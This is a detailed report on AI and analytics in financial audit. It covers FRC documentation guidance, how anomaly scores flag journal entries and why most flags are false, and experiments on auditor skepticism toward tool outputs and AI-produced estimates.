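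Because the planted errors were in management's analysis and the change was in how auditors weighed the evidence, these were not commission errors. Koreff and Perreault attribute the change to how auditors expected their supervisor to evaluate them. With the better-regarded tool, auditors expected more credit for a conclusion the client would like. The tool's reputation may have made it easier to justify the answer they thought the partner wanted.

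The evidence is fairly thin. If the researchers divided the participants evenly among the four combinations, each group had only 21 people. Every participant also heard which way the partner leaned, so the study can't show what effect a tool's reputation has when the partner expresses no view. Koreff and Perreault had completed an earlier version of the study by August 2020, and the tool they described was an analytics product, not a generative assistant.

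Still, a firm can easily act on the finding. When it announces a tool, it can say which errors the tool caught and missed in testing, and leave out claims that the tool is the most advanced on the market. Partners can also say plainly that they worry about missed misstatements. Releasing a tool centrally creates another difficulty, because most teams then use a test that somebody else designed. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reported that auditors in that position are less likely to follow up red flags.

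### Monitoring and renewed approval

After releasing their tools, the six firms mainly counted how many teams used the more popular ones, typically to manage licences. None had formal monitoring to quantify the tools' effect on audit quality. One firm reported usage against targets for certain key tools. Such targets could do harm, because a team that correctly decides a tool is unsuitable for its client lowers the usage figure.

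The FRC encouraged firms to find measures of quality. In January 2026 a KPMG UK spokesperson told City AM that technology deployed at scale had improved audit quality, including by providing additional insights, but the article, *AI-enhanced deception*, gives no measurements to support the claim. For each tool, a firm could start by recording the misstatements the tool flagged and those the team found by other means.

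Most firms renewed a tool's approval only when they changed the tool, and they generally relied on its owner to notice when a change required a new approval. Two firms asked owners to confirm every year that nothing significant had changed, and one set a maximum of three years between approvals. The three-year limit is valuable because a tool can become unsuitable even if its code stays the same. For example, a tool built for one-off sales may process revenue incorrectly after a retailer starts selling annual subscriptions.

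The firms also generally did not monitor whether teams used only authorised, current versions of tools. They relied on preventive controls, such as blocking downloads and removing old software remotely. Some had written policies for retiring tools.

Certification now matters more to UK supervision. In *Regulator unveils major overhaul to its audit supervision*, City AM reported that the FRC was making firms' systems of quality management its primary focus and planned to phase in the new approach from April 2026. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) found that most of the largest firms were strengthening these systems, but the progress did not always carry through to individual audits.

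### What belongs on the audit file

Alongside the thematic review, the FRC published *AI in audit* (2025), its guidance on documenting AI tools. The FRC said the guidance introduced no new requirements and was meant partly to prevent excessive documentation. The guidance divides the records between the firm's central team and the audit file.

| Subject | Central records | Audit file |
|---|---|---|
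| Purpose | What the tool does, how the firm developed it and why it chose the model | A brief description and the tool's purpose on this audit |
| Suitability | Criteria for suitable data, transactions, clients or tasks | The team's assessment against those criteria |
| Approval | Certification steps, tests and governance | Evidence of approval, unless it covers every audit |
| Version | Dates when the firm approved and retired each version | The version number, unless controls block all but the latest approved one |
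| Data and settings | Sources of training and test data | Data or prompts entered, changes to settings, and how the team ensured complete and accurate data |
| Output | Guidance on interpreting it, including ways to reduce automation bias | How the team used it to reach a conclusion or plan more work |

A firm can keep more of a tool's documentation centrally when more audits use the tool. The firm may be unable to obtain the full development history of a vendor's tool, in which case it can rely on independent assurance that the tool works. If the vendor updates the tool continuously without version numbers, the firm has to record how it makes sure the tool remains suitable.

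The single sentence in the 60-invoice workpaper would fall short of this guidance too. If a team runs a tool several times, auditors may use professional judgment to decide whether to document every run or only the last. That seems too lenient when the choice of run determines what they test.

An audit file may not need to mention chatbots or tools that draft workpapers if an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the opinion without that information. The FRC also suggests that a team can document less about a language model that researches a client's business if the team checks all the outputs against the cited sources. This is reasonable for what the model wrote, but checking citations won't reveal what it left out, such as a lawsuit.

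In its March 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI, the FRC encouraged firms to consider AI tools within their wider duties under ISQM (UK) 1 (announced in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). *The risks and rewards of AI*, a summary by the law firm RPC, lists certification among the ways to reduce the risks, along with staff education and human review.

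*AI in audit* also gives a hypothetical example of how a team should treat an approved tool. A firm builds a model that looks for unusual journal entries at a listed retailer. The designers recognise that the model may treat entries as normal if staff consistently post them to the wrong accounts. They address this limit by combining the model with fixed rules that flag unusual pairs of accounts. They also make the tool show which features of an entry contributed most to its score, so auditors can choose a suitable follow-up.

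On the audit, the tool flags some entries because their values are uncommon for journals with that description at that time of day. The team finds that the values are correct, but the firm's methodology also requires it to watch for signs that the scoring is systematically flawed on this client. The team realises that the unflagged entries with the same description may be the unusual ones. It examines them and finds that the transactions are genuine but the descriptions are wrong. It then records why it believes the problem is limited to these entries. Central testing could not have found the error because it was in the client's own ledger.

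## Letting a tool score risk and choose what to test

A journal entry records a transaction or an adjustment in a company's ledger. The entry for a $5,000 invoice, for example, adds $5,000 to both revenue and the amount customers owe. A manager who wants to inflate revenue can post the same entry without an invoice. Material frauds often involve inappropriate or unauthorised entries, according to the PCAOB's *Audit Focus Points a Lens on Journal Entries*, and auditing standards require auditors to test journal entries. Software increasingly selects which entries auditors review. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* mentions a KPMG tool that scans millions of entries for anomalies.

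### From the ledger to a list

Suppose a finance manager posts $480,000 to consulting revenue at 11:40 p.m. on 31 December. The software first turns the entry into features, properties it can compare across the ledger. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) used ten features on the ledgers of four real companies: the two accounts, the currency, the tax code, the user, the payment period, how far the amount was from a typical one, and whether the posting had a text, a round amount or a document date outside the financial year. Their data did not include the time of posting, so a model built on them could not use the late hour.

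The software then calculates a score. A rule-based tool might give two points for a posting after 10 p.m. and three for a manual revenue entry on the last day of the year. Auditors can easily explain such a score. But rules catch only patterns that auditors already know, and some produce many false positives, as *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (2026) points out.

An anomaly model learns what is usual in the ledger and scores each entry by how far it departs from that. It needs no labelled examples of past misstatements, which auditors almost never have. A nearest-neighbour model, for instance, finds the entries most similar to the $480,000 posting. In the version Gronewald and colleagues used, the score is the distance to the fifth most similar entry. Other models compress each entry into a few numbers, rebuild it from those numbers, and give a high score if the result differs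 a lot from the original. Some methods instead forecast weekly or monthly totals and look for deviations, according to *Anomaly Detection in Double-entry Bookkeeping Data by Federated Learning System* (2025).

Finally, someone sets a cut-off. The tool may list every entry above a threshold score, or only as many of the highest-scoring entries as the team has time to review.

### Unusual entries and misstated entries

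An anomaly score measures how unusual an entry is. *Detection of Anomalies in Large Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks* (2017) distinguishes global anomalies, which have a rare individual value, from local anomalies, which combine common values in a rare way. A posting to an account that nobody else uses is a global anomaly. A posting that pairs the payroll account with the sales account may be a local one, even though staff use both accounts every day.

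Neither kind is necessarily a misstatement, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance of error. Gronewald and colleagues also ran their models on an artificial ledger for a fictional trading company. For five of the nine models, at least 96 of the 100 highest-scoring entries were legitimate postings to rarely used accounts, such as wages, rent and utilities.

Many misstatements also look ordinary. If a company books a sale to a regular customer a week too early, the customer, amount and accounts all match those of correctly recorded sales. An error that staff repeat all year can become part of what the model treats as usual, as the designers recognised in the FRC's retailer example.

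### One million entries

In an invented example, a ledger holds 1,000,000 entries, of which 100 are misstated. The tool flags 80 percent of the misstated entries and 1 percent of the correct ones.

| | Misstated | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9,999 | 10,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 989,901 | 989,921 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 80 of the 10,079 flagged entries, or 0.8 percent, are misstated. Most flags are false because correct entries far outnumber misstated ones. The tool is still useful, because a flagged entry is about 80 times as likely to be misstated as an entry picked at random.

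The same tool would look much better in a test with more planted errors. In their main comparison, Gronewald and colleagues made 1.5 percent of the postings in each company ledger anomalous. At that rate, the tool in the example would raise 21,850 flags on a million entries, and 55 percent of them would mark real errors. A team told that most of a tool's flags were correct in a trial should ask how common errors were in the trial data.

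If the team does not look further at entries because the tool did not flag them, the 20 unflagged misstatements become omission errors. An auditor who treats every unflagged entry as correct will be right 99.998 percent of the time but will miss a fifth of the misstatements.

A random check of the unflagged entries is unlikely to reveal the problem. If the team picks 60, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 misstatements is about 0.12 percent. It would have to check about 138,000 for a 95 percent chance. If it finds no errors in the 60, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of the unflagged entries are wrong. A check of this size would reveal a widespread fault, but 5 percent is still nearly 50,000 entries.

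The value of misstatements may matter more than their number. Twenty errors of $100 each are trivial, while one fictitious sale of $5 million could be material. The team can therefore give larger entries a greater chance of selection. If the 20 misstated entries make up 2 percent of the total value of all unflagged entries, 60 selections weighted by value have about a 70 percent chance of including at least one. Weighting by value works poorly for amounts that the company recorded too low, and it can't detect sales the company never recorded.

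### Choosing the cut-off

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for another. The stricter and looser settings below are also invented.

| Cut-off | Misstated entries flagged | Correct entries flagged | Share of flags that are real | Misstatements missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% | 50 |
| As in the example | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% | 20 |
| Loose | 95 | 99,990 | 0.1% | 5 |

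Going from the strict setting to the middle one adds about 300 flags for each additional misstatement caught. Going from the middle setting to the loose one adds about 6,000 for each. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how large the missed misstatements could be and on what other tests might find them. If a team sets the cut-off by the number of entries it can review before the deadline, its staffing determines how many misstatements it misses. The partner should know who chose the cut-off and why.

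### What the selected entries can prove

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* lets auditors test all items, test specific items or draw a sample. Testing entries because they look suspicious or unusual counts as testing specific items. Under the standard, this is not sampling, and auditors cannot project the results to the whole population.

In the million-entry ledger, for example, if the team projected the 0.8 percent error rate among the flagged entries to the whole ledger, it would estimate about 7,900 misstatements instead of 100. If the team tested the 60 highest-scoring entries and found no errors, it would still know very little about the other 999,940. An auditor can draw a conclusion about untested entries from a random sample because every entry has a known chance of selection.

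The tool compared all one million entries with one another but did not check any of them against a contract or a delivery record, so this was not full-population testing. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, choosing an unsuitable procedure is part of nonsampling risk, which a larger sample does not reduce.

### Kinds of misstatement that a tool rarely finds

The 80 percent detection rate in the example is an average, so the tool could still miss almost every misstatement of a particular kind. Gronewald and colleagues looked for such gaps by planting five kinds of anomaly in the company ledgers, including extreme amounts and postings to previously unused accounts. On the largest ledger, with about 280,000 postings, three of the models each placed an average of 98 planted anomalies in their top 100, and at least 95.8 of those were postings to previously unused accounts. An auditor who tested those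 100 postings would have examined almost no other kind of anomaly. The nearest-neighbour model found only 34 anomalies in its top 100, but they were less concentrated in one kind.

The way the software coded the data mattered as much as the choice of model. The software gave each unused account its own column, which made it stand out, but coded the account on the other side of the entry mainly by how often it appeared. When the researchers planted an unused account on that other side, no model ranked more than 15 percent of those cases in its top 100 on any ledger.

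Some errors are visible only when an auditor compares two entries. On the artificial ledger, 20 payment entries referred to unrelated transactions. Even a model trained on the correct answers ranked none of them in its top 1,000, because it examined one row at a time. When the researchers compared each clearing entry with the entry it was supposed to settle, all 20 ranked in the top 1,000. They recommend keeping rule-based tests of linked documents until anomaly models can use these links.

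The researchers also retrained a model on the findings of a simulated auditor. In 100 reviews of the artificial ledger, the number of anomalies found rose on average from 40 to 68, but the number of kinds of anomaly rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight, so the model mostly learned to find more anomalies of the kinds it could already find. This result comes from three runs on one ledger, which the lead author's group had created. Planted anomalies may also be easier or harder to find than real misstatements.

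### Checks open to the auditor

The most direct way to check a tool is to plant errors in the data and see whether the tool flags them. Firms can do this when they certify a tool, and a team can do it on a copy of its client's ledger. If the tool flags all 50 planted fictitious sales, the team can be 95 percent confident that it would flag at least 94 percent of errors like these. If it flags only three, the team needs another test. The team should avoid planting so many errors that the model learns to treat them as normal.

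The team can also write its own list of suspicious patterns before opening the tool's output. At a company under pressure to meet a loan covenant, the list might include late manual entries that raise profit. The team then tests any entries that match the list, whether or not the tool flagged them. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* on journal entries lists failing to select entries that address the potential for material misstatement among the common deficiencies at auditors of smaller public companies.

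An independent list can also give a rough estimate of the tool's detection rate. If the list leads the team to ten misstatements and the tool had flagged eight of them, the tool may be catching about 80 percent of misstatements. That figure will be too high if the list and the tool both rely on the same obvious signs, and ten cases are too few for a precise estimate.

Lowering the threshold lets auditors see entries just below the cut-off, which can reveal new kinds of problems. On the artificial ledger, the first 250 entries from two of the simplest models included only two of the eight kinds of anomaly, but the first 1,386 included all eight. This approach is much less reliable for finding rare misstatements. In the million-entry example, the looser setting adds about 90,000 flags, and a random check of 300 of them has only a 5 percent chance of finding any of the 15 additional misstatements.

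Other procedures do not depend on the score. The team can ask customers to confirm what they owe, compare December sales with January delivery records, or predict revenue from the number of units shipped. Process-mining software reconstructs the steps of each transaction, which may reveal broken links between documents. Mugwira (2023), in *Implications to the Audit Process of Auditing that uses Data Analytics Tools*, found that auditors regarded the software's output as relevant evidence.

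Rules and scores also work well together. Only 2.5 percent of the artificial ledger's weekend and out-of-hours entries were anomalous. When the best model ranked these entries, 23 of its top 100 were anomalous.

### Experiments on flags and visual patterns

Experiments have mostly examined how auditors respond when analytics flag a problem. There is much less evidence on how auditors treat the entries a tool leaves unflagged.

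Koreff (2022), in *Are auditors' reliance on conclusions from data analytics impacted*, tested whether the type of model and the type of data change auditors' plans. Auditors received conclusions from either an anomaly model or a predictive model, which forecasts an outcome from past cases, and the model had analysed either financial or nonfinancial data. When the data was financial, auditors added more hours to the audit budget for conclusions from a predictive model than for those from an anomaly model, and the reverse was true when the data was nonfinancial.

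*Do different data analytics impact auditor's decisions?* (Brazel, Ehimwenma and Koreff, 2022), a summary for practitioners, reports that when a predictive model identified a risk, auditors added more hours to the budget if the model had used financial data. The type of data made no difference when an anomaly model identified the risk. Budgeted hours alone cannot show whether auditors responded too much or too little, because that depends on how often each model's warnings are right.

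In *Inheriting vs. Developing Audit Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues report that auditors follow up red flags less when someone else designed the test, and attribute this to a weaker sense of ownership. Their experiment, published in the Journal of Accounting Research in September 2025, used an analytic test that identified a sign of fraud (North Carolina State University, 2025). The same effect could lead auditors to dismiss correct flags from a centrally released scoring tool. If auditors in the million-entry example dismissed half of the 80 correct flags, they would miss 40 misstatements, twice as many as the tool itself missed.

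The timing of analytics also affects auditors' judgment. Rose, Rose and colleagues (2017), in *When Should Audit Firms Introduce Analyses of Big Data*, gave visualizations of large data sets to 127 senior auditors from two Big Four firms. Auditors who saw the visualizations before more traditional audit evidence had difficulty recognising patterns in them. When the patterns contradicted management's claims, auditors who saw the visualizations after the traditional evidence worried more about misstatements and added more hours to the budget.

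The study used charts, so it is unclear whether a ranked list would have the same effect. Its finding is also hard to apply, because teams need risk scores early in the audit to decide what to test. A team could use the scores for planning, then return to the charts after reading the contracts, while it still has time to test more entries.

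## Responding to thousands of flagged exceptions

In the million-entry example, the tool flags 10,079 entries, of which 80 are misstatements. If an auditor spends ten minutes on each flag, reviewing them all takes about 1,680 hours, or 42 forty-hour weeks. The auditor spends 21 hours and clears about 125 correct entries for each misstatement found. Ten minutes is also optimistic, because it may be enough time to open an invoice but not to get an answer from a customer.

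Few teams have time to investigate thousands of flags, so they have to shorten the list. They can group flags that have the same cause, refine the test, rank the flags or check a random sample. Each of these methods can be sound, but auditors can also use them to explain exceptions away, closing flags for plausible reasons without evidence that the reasons are true.

### Grouping flags by cause

Suppose 6,000 of the flags are entries posted at 2 a.m., and the client's financial controller says the payroll system posts overnight. If the controller is right, one explanation covers all 6,000, and checking them one at a time would waste 1,000 hours.

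The team might look at 25 of these entries, see that all 25 are payroll, and close the group. This is a weak check, because if someone had hidden 12 false entries among the 6,000, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them only about 5 percent of the time. An employee who knows that auditors dismiss overnight entries could also post a false one overnight to avoid review.

Testing the explanation on every entry is much better. If the payroll system created the entries, each should match a line in that system's records, and software can compare all 6,000. If 5,960 match, the team can close those and put the other 40 back on the list. A match establishes where an entry came from, but not that the payroll amount is right, so the team still needs its usual payroll tests.

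Grouping exceptions under vague labels is dangerous because "timing difference" and "year-end adjustment" fit almost any entry, and the label often comes from the people who posted it. If the controller calls the $480,000 posting to consulting revenue a year-end adjustment, the auditor still doesn't know whether the client earned the money. To find out, the auditor needs the contract and evidence that the client did the work.

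### Refining the test

Some tests produce thousands of flags because they assume something false about the client. Suppose a test flags 2,119 entries for being posted outside office hours, but the client's warehouse runs a night shift. The auditor confirms the shift from staff rosters and changes the test to allow for it. The change is justified because it follows from a fact about the client, and the auditor would have made it even if the test had flagged only a few entries.

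A team under pressure might instead raise the score threshold until the list fits the budget. The strict cut-off from the earlier example shortens the list to 1,050 flags and saves about 1,500 hours, but it also drops 30 of the 80 misstatements, and the team can't tell from the shorter list that they are missing.

To guard against this, the team can repeat the planted-error check on the refined test. It can also keep the old list and check some of the entries that the refined test no longer flags. The workpaper should record how many flags each change removed and why.

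### Ranking by several criteria

In 2016, Dauksas and No (2016) presented a method for ranking outliers at a symposium on continuous auditing. They warned that large numbers of suspicious transactions tend to cause information overload, in which auditors have more material than they can process well. No, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Multidimensional audit data selection (MADS)*, later published the framework. In the 2016 version, selection works as follows:

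1. Software looks for outliers in the whole population instead of a sample.
2. If there are too many outliers, the auditor applies filters designed for this client. These depend on the purpose of the test, the type of transaction, the industry, the size of a possible misstatement and the auditor's experience.
3. Each entry that remains gets a suspicion score based on weights, and the auditor starts with the highest scores.
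4. As an optional check, the auditor samples the entries that the earlier steps eliminated. The method passes if the remaining risk is low enough that these entries need no further work.

The weights can come from auditors' knowledge, from estimated probabilities or from Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence:

revised odds = original odds × likelihood ratio

A filter's likelihood ratio is how many times more often misstated entries match it than correct entries do. In the example, the original odds that a flagged entry is misstated are 80 to 9,999, or about 1 to 125. Suppose 60 percent of the misstated flagged entries are manual revenue entries, compared with 5 percent of the correct ones. The ratio is 12, so a flagged manual revenue entry has odds of 12 to 125, a probability of about 9 percent. If the entry also lacks a supporting document, and that filter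 has a ratio of 5, the odds rise to 60 to 125, a probability of about 32 percent.

Together, the two filters have raised the probability from under 1 percent to 32 percent. But multiplying the ratios assumes that the filters are independent among both misstated and correct entries. If manual entries usually lack documents anyway, the missing document adds little and 32 percent is too high. Auditors also rarely have enough confirmed misstatements to estimate the ratios, so many of them will be educated guesses.

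The auditor still has to decide how far down the list to go. Dauksas and No base this decision on the risk of the account, the level of risk the auditor can accept, and the time and cost of checking. A software manual, Caseware's *Journal Entry Relevance Ranking*, suggests that firms might follow historical sample sizes and select, for example, the top 25 entries. With 80 misstatements on the list, even a perfect ranking would leave 55 outside the top 25. Past sample size is a poor basis for deciding where to stop because it reflects how much work the team used to do.

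The results of the review give an audit team a better reason to stop or continue than the number of entries reviewed. If flags 301 to 400 contained five misstatements, the team could hardly defend stopping at 400. The team should also set each filter's weight before anyone opens the entries. Otherwise it can easily lower the weight of a filter that keeps turning up awkward entries.

In 2016 the researchers still planned to test whether their method made audits more effective. *Examining the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Full Population Testing versus Traditional Sampling* (Huang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) has since compared the two approaches on purchase transactions. Full-population testing identified problematic transactions more effectively and efficiently. Three of the four researchers also wrote the 2019 framework, so a comparison by an independent group would be valuable.

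### Sampling the flags

A random sample of the flags contains, on average, the same share of real errors as the full list. For this reason Svanberg (2025), in *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing*, does not consider random sampling an effective way to prioritise exceptions. But a sample does let an auditor draw conclusions about a population, as the FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* explains. Here, the population is the flags that nobody will check one by one.

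The sample has to be large enough that it will probably include a misstatement. A random sample of 60 of the 10,079 flags would contain none about 62 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for a sample of 300. If the team finds two misstatements in 300, the simplest estimate is that the full list holds about 67. A team that corrects those two, calls them isolated and closes the list is dismissing the rest without support, unless it has evidence of a cause that could not affect other entries.

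Sampling works better once the other steps have shortened the list. An invented plan for the 10,079 flags might look like this:

| Step | Flags covered | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Match overnight entries to the payroll records | 5,960 | 20 |
| Correct the office-hours rule and check some of the removed flags | 2,119 | 15 |
| Check the highest-ranked flags | 400 | 67 |
| Check a random 300 of the rest | 1,600 | 50 |
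| Total | 10,079 | 152 |

The plan takes less than a tenth of the original time. If ten misstatements remained among the last 1,600 flags, the sample of 300 would include at least one about 87 percent of the time, and the team would then have to test more. The team closes 80 percent of the flags using the payroll and office-hours explanations at the top of the table, so a mistake in either could matter much more than a mistake in the ranking.

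The size of the tested population can mislead auditors. In her doctoral thesis, *The human factor in the audit technology transformation* (2025), Xiaoxing Li found that auditors evaluating evidence from full-population testing are prone to attribute substitution, which means answering an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, an auditor might ask how many entries the test covered instead of how many flags the team resolved with evidence.

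### False alarms and rewards

An auditor who has just cleared 50 false alarms may give the next flag only a glance. *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions* (Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on this problem, in which practising auditors received red flags from data analytic tools. The experiment examined how the tools' false positive rate affected auditors' skepticism, and whether consistent rewards for skepticism could increase it.

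When false positives were more common, the auditors were less skeptical. Consistent rewards significantly increased skepticism overall, but not when the false positive rate was higher.

With each false alarm, auditors learn that the next check will probably take time and find nothing. In theory, a consistent reward should counter this even when nearly all flags are false, because it gives auditors credit for a sensible check whatever the check finds. Perhaps the auditors no longer regarded a check as sensible once false alarms were common, and so did not expect credit for it. Or the reward may have been too small to make up for the wasted hours.

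Firms most need auditors to stay alert when they face long lists of mostly false flags, but praising staff for working through such a list might have little effect. A firm would do better to reduce the false positives first. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues likewise recommend calibrating the tools as well as changing the culture.

These results may not carry over to newer tools. The literature review *The effects of person-specific, task, and environmental factors on digital transformation* (Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko, 2022) concentrated on analytics that describe data or help diagnose a pattern, because predictive tools were less common.

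### Supervisors who judge by the result

Suppose two junior auditors each spend a day investigating the same kind of red flag and do equally good work. One finds a misstatement, and the other finds that the red flag was caused by a warehouse closing for repairs. Both were right to investigate, since neither could know the answer beforehand.

Supervisors tend to judge skeptical staff by whether they find a misstatement. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer, 2019) replicated a 2016 study by Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart of how auditors evaluate such staff. Evaluators rewarded staff whose appropriate skepticism uncovered a misstatement and penalised those who were appropriately skeptical but found none. Researchers call this an outcome effect because the result changes the evaluation of an equally good decision. The remedy tested in the 2019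 study failed.

A tool that raises many false alarms makes the outcome effect much worse. On the list of 10,079 flags, 99.2 percent of careful checks end with an innocent explanation. A junior whose supervisor judges by results will therefore be criticized for almost every check, and can avoid most of that criticism by accepting the client's first answer.

Rewarding skepticism that finds nothing can also backfire. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer ran three experiments on rewards for what they call costly skepticism, which was appropriate at the time but added costs and found no misstatement (abstract, NC State, 2021). After such a reward, auditors could become less skeptical on later tasks that contained red flags. The researchers explain that auditors saw the reward as better than they had expected, so they approached the next task feeling they were ahead and had something to lose, and avoided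 risk.

This seems to conflict with the benefit that Barr-Pulliam and colleagues found, but consistency may explain the difference. A reward that comes every time is not a surprise, so it should not leave auditors feeling unexpectedly ahead. A partner who praises one fruitless investigation and complains about the next may do more harm than one who never gives praise.

Some supervisors reward appropriate skepticism. Brazel told NC State that they tend to be people who can suspend judgment and who understand that auditors will usually investigate several innocent red flags for each one that reveals fraud. Auditors who had been rewarded for their own skepticism were also more willing to reward juniors for it. These are associations, so they do not establish that rewarding juniors will make them better supervisors.

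### Tests that someone else built

Auditors can also ignore a flag when they have seen no false alarms. *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023), the experiment on inherited tests mentioned earlier, offers the most detailed evidence. Its participants were 173 senior auditors in the Netherlands with an average of four and a half years' experience. The tool was a set of five line graphs, not a machine-learning model or a generative assistant.

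The auditors had to judge whether the sales of a sporting goods division were reasonable. Sales had grown steadily, in line with the budget and the industry. But one graph compared sales with nonfinancial measures, such as the number of employees and customers, which had fallen sharply. Earlier research had found this pattern at companies that committed fraud, though it may also have an innocent explanation.

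The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the case. Some partly developed the test themselves. They wrote down what data they would use, read that they had spent 20 hours on the work, and drew one graph that did not contain the red flag. Others learned that a colleague, Sam, had built the graphs. Both groups then received the same five graphs and supporting data. Everyone also read that the work was about to go over budget and that the client's filing deadline was near.

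The groups were small. About 19 of the 35 people who had developed the test (54 percent) concluded that more testing was necessary, compared with about 9 of the 34 who had inherited it (26 percent).

A press release on AlphaGalileo applied the 54 percent figure to auditors who both asked for more work and went to their boss or the client's management. In the working paper, the figure covers only auditors who decided that more testing was necessary. The researchers separately measured whether auditors would test the red flag, ask management about it or tell their own manager. The gap on that measure was smaller, 37 percent compared with 21 percent, and the evidence was weaker (p = 0.07, one-tailed). If inheriting a test made no difference, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time.

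When the researchers asked afterwards about inconsistencies in the data, 29 percent of inheritors and 31 percent of developers mentioned the red flag, so the inheritors did not simply overlook it. The two groups were also similarly confident that the graphs were reliable, but they differed in what they did next. Developers felt somewhat more strongly that the graphs were their own, and the researchers' statistical analysis linked this feeling to the decision to do more testing.

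The remedy was a one-page memo from Sam. It listed the data sources and graphs, and recorded 16 hours spent choosing and checking the data and 4 designing the graphs. Among inheritors who received the memo, 47 percent would test or raise the red flag, compared with 21 percent of those who did not receive it, a statistically significant improvement. The share who wanted more testing rose from 26 to 34 percent, which was not statistically significant, but Brazel called 34 percent "substantially better" in North Carolina State University's release.

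It is less clear why the memo helped. The abstract of the journal version, *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (2026), attributes the effects to ownership, but the working paper found no significant overall link between the memo, ownership and the decision to test further. In that paper, the memo helped only auditors who scored above average on a questionnaire about empathy. Among them, 55 percent of those with the memo would test or raise the red flag, compared with 11 percent of those without it. This result came from dividing small groups after the main analysis, so another study would have to confirm it.

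Still, the memo is cheap, and a firm could add how often the test's flags are false, which Sam left out.

Another group received only the underlying data, without graphs. Of these auditors, 53 percent would test or raise the red flag, compared with 21 percent of those who had inherited the graphs. They also spent about 42 percent longer on the data than the developers did. An inherited tool may therefore save time partly because auditors do less of the thinking, although this experiment involved one red flag, not thousands.

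### When ignoring flags is reasonable

An auditor who ignores every flag in the million-entry example will be right 99.2 percent of the time but will miss all 80 misstatements the tool caught. Whether to ignore a flag depends on both how often the tool is wrong and what a missed error would cost. If an auditor's time costs $150 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $25. At a 0.8 percent chance of a misstatement, the check is worthwhile if missing the error would do more than about $3,150 of harm. The auditor can reasonably skip an isolated flag on a $200 entry, but not the one on the $480,000 posting. Many small entries with the same fault need a different calculation because their total could be material.

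Auditors who follow up less on a noisier tool are therefore not necessarily biased. Some of the decline that Barr-Pulliam and colleagues observed may have been sensible, since further investigation was less likely to find a misstatement. Auditors are poorly calibrated, however, if they reduce their checks by more than the error rate justifies, or dismiss large and small flags alike. They also show algorithm aversion if they would have followed up the same list from a colleague with the same record. Noise does not justify the inheritors' behavior in the Dutch experiment, because they saw the same graphs as the developers and trusted the graphs about as much.

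Auditors can also misjudge how noisy a tool is. An auditor who checks 100 random flags from the million-entry list will find no misstatement about 45 percent of the time, and may decide that the tool is useless even though it flags 80 percent of the misstatements in the ledger. An auditor who then stops checking flags won't discover the mistake. Pooling results across the team, or across similar clients, would give a much better estimate than any one junior's experience.

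If the pooled results confirm that a test is too noisy to be worth following up, the team should withdraw it, record why and get its evidence another way. The team should not keep the test on file as proof that it examined every entry if it has not reviewed the flags, which could later become evidence in court.

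## Weighing an AI estimate that contradicts management

An auditor can usually resolve a flagged entry by finding the contract or delivery record behind it, but no document can show how much a bank will lose on its loans, because most of the losses have yet to happen. If the audit firm's model estimates higher losses than management does, nobody can prove either estimate, and the auditor must decide how much weight to give each.

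### How auditors test an estimate

Suppose a borrower has stopped paying a $10 million loan on an office building, and the bank expects to recover what it can by selling the building. The last appraisal was $9 million, and property prices have risen since. If management assumes prices rose 8 percent, it will value the building at $9.72 million and expect to lose $280,000. If prices rose only 3 percent, the building is worth $9.27 million and the expected loss is $730,000. The allowance for loan losses is the total of such expected losses, and every dollar added to it reduces profit. Changing this one assumption by five percentage points changes the expected loss by $450,000 on this loan, and would change it by about $28 million on 62 loans like it.

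*Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) presents an experimental case about the audit of an insurer's claims reserve. In the case, the audit team tested the client's controls, checked its calculations, traced the data to their sources and compared earlier estimates with what later happened (a look-back analysis). A specialist from the audit firm then developed an independent estimate.

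Management's arithmetic and data for the office loan could be correct whether it assumed 8 percent or 3 percent. The dispute is about the assumption, so the auditor needs other evidence about property prices. A competing figure from a specialist or a model is most useful here.

### The same figure from a person or an AI system

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested whether auditors give their firm's figure less weight when an AI system produced it. Their 2019 working paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, reports the design and the dollar amounts. The participants were 170 senior auditors from Big Four firms, with an average of four years' experience. Only 4 percent had worked with an AI system on an audit.

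Each participant played the auditor in charge at a fictional bank. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the loan-loss allowance was too low and earnings were $28 million too high. As with the office building, the firm and management disagreed about how far to raise old appraisals. Management was confident in its method and preferred not to adjust.

The researchers randomly assigned auditors to read that the firm's evidence came from either its internal valuation specialists or Amadeus, its own AI system. Both groups saw the same evidence, and neither used a working AI system. They also read that the firm had approved the source and considered it reasonably accurate.

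The researchers also varied how management had updated the appraisals. In one version, management applied monthly market data to every building. Office values in Indianapolis, for example, rose by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 percent in the last three months of 2017, so a $10 million appraisal from September became about $10.23 million. In the other version, loan officers and credit analysts relied on brokers' opinions and their own research. The published article calls the first set of inputs relatively objective and the second relatively subjective. Management's final values were the same in both versions.

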